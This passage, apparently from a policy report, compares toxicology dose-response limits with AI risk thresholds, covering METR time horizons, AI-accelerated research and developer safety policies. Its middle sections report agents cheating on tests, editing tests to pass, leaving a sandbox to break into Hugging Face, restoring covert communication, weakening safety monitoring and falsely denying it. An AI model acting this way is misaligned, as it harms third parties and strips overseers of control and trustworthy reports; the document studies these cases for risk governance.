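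Even a clear rise in losses would not by itself show that AI caused it. AI developers increasingly report that attackers, including some with links to states, use their models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that incident reports and intelligence on attackers rarely let anyone attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

### What the figures could test

Yearly losses can still reveal a very large error. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If no rise appears in the yearly figures, the modellers have something to review. A tenfold rise in ransomware losses would stand out even from the swings in Sophos's figures. But a twofold or threefold increase, which both the small-firm calculation and the worm survey suggest, could easily go unnoticed or appear by chance.

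Narrower data would help. Anterola and colleagues want to replace the placeholder values in their model with figures from victim surveys, insurance claims, ransomware records and reports by the teams that respond to attacks. They also hope to use the incident reports required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Insurance claims seem especially promising, because an insurer knows how many firms it covers and can calculate a rate of attacks per firm. GovAI suggests looking more directly for signs of AI use, for example by checking malicious software for AI-written code and following criminals' discussions of AI tools. These signs could show whether attackers had used AI, which is the dose in this case, but would not measure the resulting harm.

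Researchers could also compare firms that depend on software whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview with firms that depend on other software. The comparison would account for changes that affect both groups, such as a police operation against a large ransomware gang. But if criminals moved from the better protected firms to the others, as the terrorists did in the two-target example, the comparison would exaggerate how much harm early access had prevented.

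The release of a freely downloadable model with similar abilities would be a better test of what AI does for attackers. Attackers would get the ability on a known date, as they did in 2017, and researchers who had already chosen a group of firms and a measure of loss could compare losses in the months before and after. Defenders would get the model on the same day, so the comparison would measure the net effect on losses, which is what a limit on harm would have to control.

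## Autonomous AI systems: measured ability without an agreed measure of harm

Some AI threat models have no human attacker. An AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Or a developer might use AI to speed up its own research so much that its systems become far more capable before anyone knows how to control them. SaferAI could at least estimate the harm from cyberattacks in dollars. Researchers have worked hard to measure what autonomous systems can do, but they have not agreed on what harm to count.

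### Reading a time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took three people one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

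chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If *s* were 1 (a value chosen for illustration), GPT-5 would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person 34 minutes, and a 20 per cent chance of completing one that takes a person about nine hours. The horizon is measured in the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. GPT-5's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

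Later models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to show where the model begins to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) adopted in January would take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added far longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

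The values also depend on the analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were all wrong by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in each variation, so the trend is much more robust than any single value, but a limit would have to be a single value.

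### A dose without a fixed unit

Unlike a milligram in toxicology, an hour of time horizon doesn't represent the same amount at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. It is therefore much easier for a developer to raise a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

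*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Suppose a model's score rises from 10 to 20 in one year and from 20 to 40 in the next. The second year's gain is twice the first if we count points, but the same if we count doublings. Scores can still rank models, which may be enough to decide which one to test first. Researchers could draw a dose-response curve on any scale that keeps the ranking, but the curve's shape would depend on the scale, so they could not extend it beyond the tested models with much confidence.

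The tasks are also tidier than real work. They are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results a computer can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project. When METR tried tasks that require judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent designs were "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

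OpenAI says its agents finish 46 per cent of the tasks its researchers delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours on such work, about what METR estimated for GPT-5 on its own, tidier tasks more than a year earlier. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may delegate harder tasks as the agents improve.

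### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right because, in some economic models, it compresses many years of progress into months. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

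Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate. They can rate far more work than people could read, but a newer model might rate the same work differently, and the raters could make the same mistakes as Claude about what counts as leading a project. The share of work Claude leads is also a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also helped with the work that people led, the gain could be much larger.

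METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

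The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. The data can't show whether the rate has doubled, because the estimate's interval starts at 1.5 and any such scale has the problem that Lewis describes.

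Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold increase takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

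The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. For a 2.5-fold increase in discoveries, the square-root rule requires about six times the labour. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, four times the labour would be enough. If the exponent were 0.3, it would take 21 times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

A randomised trial can measure part of this more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compared two doses of AI help, but it was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and it measured improvements in program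 speed rather than harm.

### What would the harm be?

Researchers have no series of disasters in which an AI system caused deaths or financial losses by acting against its developer's wishes, and nobody would wait for one in order to draw a dose-response curve. Those deaths and losses would be the obvious response to measure, since they are what most people worry about and the equivalent of cancer deaths among the atomic bomb survivors.

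Faster AI research could serve as an earlier sign, but it is an intermediate endpoint at best. The European agencies that disagreed about bisphenol A at least knew which diseases the extra immune cells might cause. With faster research, even the direction of the effect is in dispute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety and help build defences against dangerous agents. Doubling the speed of research might therefore be dangerous only if safety work failed to keep up.

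Unauthorised actions by agents are a third candidate, and probably the most practical, since they already happen. But they vary enormously in importance. An agent might edit a test so that its program appears to pass, or it might break into another company. An expert body would have to decide how many minor actions equal one serious one, or count only the serious ones and have very little data.

Even a claim that the risk is low is hard to check without an agreed endpoint. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion, though that does not mean the risk was high. METR and Anthropic were arguing about whether a chain of reasoning held, whereas a toxicologist in a similar dispute could ask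 for a larger experiment.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

A person who could rob a bank usually doesn't, and the same separation applies to AI agents. Ability is whether an agent would succeed if it tried to do something harmful. Tendency is how often it tries. Opportunity covers how many agents are running, what they have access to, and whether anyone would stop them. This invented example gives every system the same ability:

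| System | Runs per year with access to sensitive systems | Share of runs with a harmful attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Harmful acts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| B | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1% | 50% | 5,000 |
| D | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Systems C and D differ by a factor of 1,000, and D has the worse tendency. A capability threshold would put all four systems in the same category.

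In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures agents' tendency to cheat on tasks by recording how often they do so in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

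Astra and Fable have the lowest cheating rates in this table even though they are among the most capable public models, so cheating does not simply increase with ability. But the rates also differ tenfold between Astra and Neon, both leading models. A regulator who knew only a model's time horizon could overestimate or underestimate its cheating rate by a large factor.

The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and ordinary work may offer fewer or different temptations. An agent may also behave better if it can tell that it is being tested. Still, a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 8,000 cases in a million runs. Tests reveal less about rarer behaviour. If a developer sees no serious violations in 10,000 independent runs, it can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, ten million runs a year would produce about 3,000 serious violations.

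The three factors affect one another. Developers give more access to agents that do better work, so opportunity tends to rise with ability. A more capable agent may also find ways to cheat that a weaker one would miss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

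A few weeks earlier, according to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had accidentally given some models in training impossible tasks, and the models had coordinated to cheat. OpenAI noticed after the activity caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, agents had restored their means of communicating, and they later used it while breaking into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

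One well-documented case can be enough to identify a hazard. The break-in shows that agents can go from cheating on a test to harming a third party, which critics might previously have dismissed as a thought experiment. It also shows why cheating is worth measuring, even when the cheating itself does little damage. But the models were taking a hacking test, so they had the ability to hack and some encouragement to do it. We can therefore infer little from this case about how often an agent that books travel or writes code would do anything similar.

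OpenAI has since published a series of reports on misbehaviour by its agents. Fortune counted 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points to another report in the series, about a breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July.

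These reports are useful to anyone designing safeguards, but they do not give a rate. The 19 cases would be about one in 5,000 if there were 100,000 runs, or about one in 50 million if there were a billion. The cluster in May and June could mean that the agents running then behaved worse, that OpenAI was running more of them, or that its staff had started looking harder. The reports also include only cases that somebody noticed and the company chose to describe. The Life Span Study could calculate rates because its researchers knew how many survivors they were following.

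The missing denominator is the number of agent runs, which someone could look up, unlike the number of would-be bioterrorists. OpenAI already tracks how much its researchers use agents. It could publish the number of runs, grouped by what the agents had access to, and how many of those runs it had checked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers disclose little about usage and that incident databases are voluntary and incompatible with one another. With data on both usage and incidents, an expert body could at least compare one model with the next.

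### Putting a number on loss of control

A quantitative model of loss of control would also need to link the rate of unauthorised acts to the damage they cause. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk modelling for advanced AI as being at an early stage, and warn that test results "alone cannot express risk". Some researchers have adapted methods from aerospace and nuclear safety to trace how a failure might spread through society. The fullest numerical example in the review is SaferAI's set of nine cyber models, which leave out agents acting on their own.

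In principle, a modeller could adapt SaferAI's chain by replacing the number of attackers with the number of agent runs, and criminals' attempts with the agents' tendency to misbehave. Tests could supply rough figures for the first few links. Experts would have to estimate the chance that an agent would stay out of its developer's control long enough to do serious damage, and the size of that damage. They would have even less evidence than forecasters had for epidemics.

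METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses a narrower risk, that of "rogue deployments", in which agents inside a company operate outside its control. METR ran the assessment as a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This narrow scope makes it much easier to investigate what agents can access and who is monitoring them. Repeated assessments could show whether the opportunity for rogue deployments is growing, which may be more useful for now than an estimate of worldwide deaths.

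Cotra's calculation about research speed is also quantitative, but it does not estimate harm. It works backward from faster progress to the help each researcher must be getting, then projects how the acceleration might compound. Estimating risk from it would also require the probability that a faster developer loses control of its systems.

### Acting without outcome data

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes METR's findings to imply that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, and expects that this would probably kill everyone (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Radiation committees could correct their early limits as they learned more from injured workers and bomb survivors. If Mowshowitz is right, waiting for outcomes makes no sense for AI because nobody would be left to correct the limits.

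Even a small chance of everyone dying could justify a halt, so his argument doesn't depend on the probability being high. It is a good argument for acting before there is a dose-response curve, but it helps less in deciding where to set the limit, because it applies about equally well to a limit set at a time horizon of ten hours, at a hundred hours, or at a level developers passed last year.

The opposing view is that the route from today's agents to runaway progress is too speculative to support a fixed limit. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. From benchmark scores, Naam estimates that the leading models of September 2026 should have had an 80 per cent time horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real research tasks inside OpenAI, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for those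 tasks. The gap falls to 33-fold when he compares the same models, and his 26.7-hour estimate is extrapolated into the range where METR had called its own measurements unreliable.

Other evaluations had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but METR was uncertain.

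This evidence weakens the case for a limit based on extrapolated time horizons. It is a much weaker argument against having any limits on autonomous agents, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be able to automate research to do so. Limiting what agents can access and how many run unmonitored would address that kind of harm whether or not Naam is right about the pace of progress.

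Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, so they cannot show whether Anthropic is further ahead, and he criticises the company for publishing so little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may be a sound reason, but an expert body asked to set a limit on acceleration would need to see the evidence.

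## Lines already drawn for AI and the reasons given for them

AI developers have set capability thresholds without a dose-response curve for any of the harms they want to prevent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written and published a policy that describes the company's thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Each company also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

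### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present version on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and has two levels. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High thresholds. In shortened form, the main ones are:

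| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use one | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating one |
| New biological or chemical weapons | The model replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
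| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: the model removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale. Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: the model is worth a mid-career engineer as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher |

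Another Anthropic threshold covers systems that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because it restricted Claude Mythos Preview for its hacking ability, though it evidently did not need a threshold to do that.

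Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its policy, a model reaches the levels for biology and cyberattacks if its help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. One level for AI research is a substantial acceleration of progress compared with historical rates. The policy attaches no probability to the biology and cyberattack levels, even though defining them by expected harm makes them sound like risk thresholds.

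The policies contain some numbers. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. The attackers it describes are a team with millions of dollars that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. These numbers describe the attackers or the size of the catastrophe, but none measures how much more likely the catastrophe becomes when a model crosses the threshold.

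OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In dollars, that is at least a hundred times less than the harm in the Preparedness Framework, yet the middle tier for biology has the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. Under the straight-line model, a regulator of carcinogens that decided to accept only a hundredth of the previous risk would lower the limit a hundredfold. OpenAI uses the same line for two levels of harm that far apart, so it cannot have calculated the line from the harm.

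### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company keep its weaker safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold, but it could not rule this out the way it had for every earlier model.

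Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card (a safety report that a developer publishes with a model), those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set two reference points in advance. A ratio of 5 or more would plausibly mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

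The result was therefore narrowly on the acceptable side. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, and if the internet group's true average had been 20 per cent instead of 25, the ratio would have been about 3.2.

The two reference points, 2.8 and 5, are a rare case of a developer publishing numbers that connect a test result to a level of risk. Anthropic based them on what it called a simplified and conservative risk model, which accounts for how many steps of an attack the AI model helps with. For example, if AI help multiplied the chance of success at each of two separate steps by 2.53, the chance of completing both would rise 6.4-fold. But the score for a written plan is not a chance of success, and Anthropic did not show how it derived the two numbers. Active Site later included Opus 4 in its laboratory trial, where novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than novices without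 it.

Anthropic's decision reversed the usual burden of proof. The company added safeguards because it had not shown that the model was safe enough, and it did not have to show first that the model was dangerous. The benchmark dose method has a similar effect, because a noisy experiment leads to a stricter limit. In both cases, people who want a less strict rule have a reason to pay for better tests.

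This reasoning doesn't require a precise estimate of harm. Righetti estimated that a model crossing a similar line would cause extra deaths valued at about $100 billion a year. If a developer thought it had only a 5 per cent chance of having built such a model, the expected harm would still be about $5 billion a year. Safeguards that cost much less and prevented most of the misuse would be worth having.

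The threat model also affected which safeguards Anthropic chose. Eight days before the release, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. The timing was convenient for the company, but the argument is sensible, and it shows that a threat model can help choose between safeguards even without probabilities.

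A bigger weakness is that nobody has specified how much doubt is too much to rule out a threshold, whereas a toxicologist who uses a 95 per cent confidence limit has to use the same one next year. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Doubt had been enough to trigger the safeguards for Opus 4, but the company ruled the threshold out for Opus 4.6 despite its doubt. The practical difference was smaller than it seems, because Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which crossing the threshold would have required.

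### OpenAI's High and Critical models

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic, OpenAI began to reason the same way about biology. It decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It repeated this explanation almost word for word for GPT-5. In 2026, it was still "treating" all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High.

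OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, uses firmer wording. It says OpenAI "determined" that both new models meet the High threshold in biology, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This doesn't seem to reflect a sudden jump in ability. SecureBio tested one of the two models before its release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes compared with earlier models rather than a distinct step up.

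OpenAI has no threshold for some of the newer tests. In one, the model has to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Turner quotes the company as saying it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for what would be concerning. In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from the model and found it weak at combining known concepts creatively. That is evidence against a Critical rating, but it depends on the judgement of two people.

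OpenAI's definition of High creates a further difficulty, because it compares novices who use the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. None of the trials described earlier used that baseline, and it would be hard to recreate in a laboratory now. A fixed baseline does have an advantage, because if the internet fills up with AI-written advice, a trial that compares AI with today's internet could find less and less uplift while novices become steadily more capable.

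OpenAI moved much faster from doubt to a conclusion about cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cited a White House official who said the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded from further tests that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

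The difference probably comes from what researchers can observe. The cyber threshold describes a model finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which researchers can test directly by giving it real software in an isolated environment. The biology threshold describes help to a novice, so a direct test needs a trial with people. Both tests measure ability, and OpenAI still has to judge how much damage would follow.

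OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions the company took in August, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run. Monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored systems did. OpenAI was responding to the break-in at Hugging Face as well as to the threshold, so these measures do not show what it would have done because of the threshold alone.

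OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol even though both are rated Critical in cybersecurity. Astra is also the first publicly released OpenAI model rated High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's thresholds therefore work like a rule that workers exposed above a certain dose must wear protective clothing, rather than a limit on the dose itself.

The protection then has to work. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test. A capability threshold would not have revealed the problem, because the model's ability in biology was much the same before and after the fix.

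### A buffer measured in computing power

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a number that resembled an uncertainty factor. It required a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model was supposed to trigger a warning test early enough that a successor with up to six times its effective compute would still be below the dangerous level.

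Toxicologists working on aspartame started from a dose that rats had eaten for two years and divided it by 100. Anthropic instead measured its buffer back from a dangerous level that nobody had observed, using a unit that describes what goes into training rather than what the model can do afterwards. A sixfold increase in effective compute might make a model slightly better at biology, or it might be enough to get a novice past the last obstacle.

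The buffer would also give less warning as progress speeds up. In an example in its current policy, Anthropic imagines that computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A sixfold buffer would then last

log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years

or about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), and the same buffer would last five months. Testing uses up some of that time. If a company tests only after effective compute has quadrupled, a model could be within a factor of 1.5 of the dangerous level by the next test.

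Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for its buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and "rough predictions". It called the risk minimal at the time but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

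The main problem was that a company could comply only by predicting the abilities of models that did not exist yet. The lack of a good reason for choosing six mattered less, since the hundredfold margin for food additives is also a convention. Replacing the number with "sufficiently far away" was more honest about what anyone knew, but it gave outsiders nothing to check.

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without saying how large they should be. As an example, it treats a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule that out. It also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, since users may later find better tools or ways of prompting it. Like an uncertainty factor, this allows for error in a known direction, but nobody has quantified the allowance.

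### How the lines have moved

Anthropic's first policy also had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that it had wanted "some threshold" while it came to understand the threats better, and that it no longer thought these abilities required stricter safeguards at the level it had chosen. The tolerance dose for X-rays was also a placeholder, but radiation limits became stricter because of later evidence. Anthropic had no outcomes to count and relaxed its threshold after thinking further about the threats.

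The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Now it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

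The argument could be right, but it is about competition rather than how much harm a given ability causes. In the National Academies' terms, it belongs to risk management. It also makes the consequences of crossing a threshold depend on other companies. If six developers each add a little to the total risk, and each says the other five would continue without it, all six might be correct while the total keeps rising. Anthropic has some protection against this, since its board and an oversight trust must approve a risk report if such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The company has also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

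Anthropic has changed the threshold for automated AI research twice since then, both times altering what counts as the dose while it was approaching the limit. In April, it clarified that doubling the rate of progress means doubling the improvement in AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that a constant overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If other causes halved the rate and AI brought it back to its original level, the model would be below the threshold. The company explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

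OpenAI announced in August that it would also revise its framework, because the framework did not cover enough of the risks that arise during training. In the same month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute about who applies the framework. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

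### What governments require

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its criteria. The code asks developers to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate its probability and severity, though the estimates may be in words instead of numbers. Developers must also define measurable risk tiers that describe what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level their model has reached. Including risk estimates in a tier's definition is optional.

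The code therefore requires a developer to draw a line but does not specify where. OpenAI's response, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm in all three areas, but the tiers describe only what a model can do. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has not defined any tiers for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation.

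California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives a company's own promises some legal force. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so the law could discourage companies from publishing numbers.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies that had signed an accord with the White House would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but they would also need a threshold to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. It is unclear from the announced deadline whether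 the standards will include one.

For now, companies set the thresholds, and their own executives usually apply them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Outside testers such as SecureBio contribute evidence but have no veto.

### Scores for the companies' policies

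Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best practices combined |
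|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including modelling how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column is more informative than the ranking of companies. Developers could raise their governance scores a great deal by copying one another, perhaps because other industries have already worked out how to govern risk. They could gain much less in risk analysis, where the researchers suggest the necessary methods may still be in development. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

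There are good reasons not to take the percentages too literally. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether a policy contains a commitment but not how good it is, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. The criteria follow a risk management scheme that SaferAI helped to develop. SaferAI also builds quantitative risk models, so companies without such models unsurprisingly score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which added regular risk reports but withdrew the promise to act regardless of competitors. No developer appears to have published a reply.

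## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether a limit needs a curve

The table sets the evidence on radiation and food chemicals beside the evidence on three kinds of harm from AI.

| | Unit of exposure | Harm counted | Source of data | Dose levels | Extrapolation | How long a result holds | Check against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
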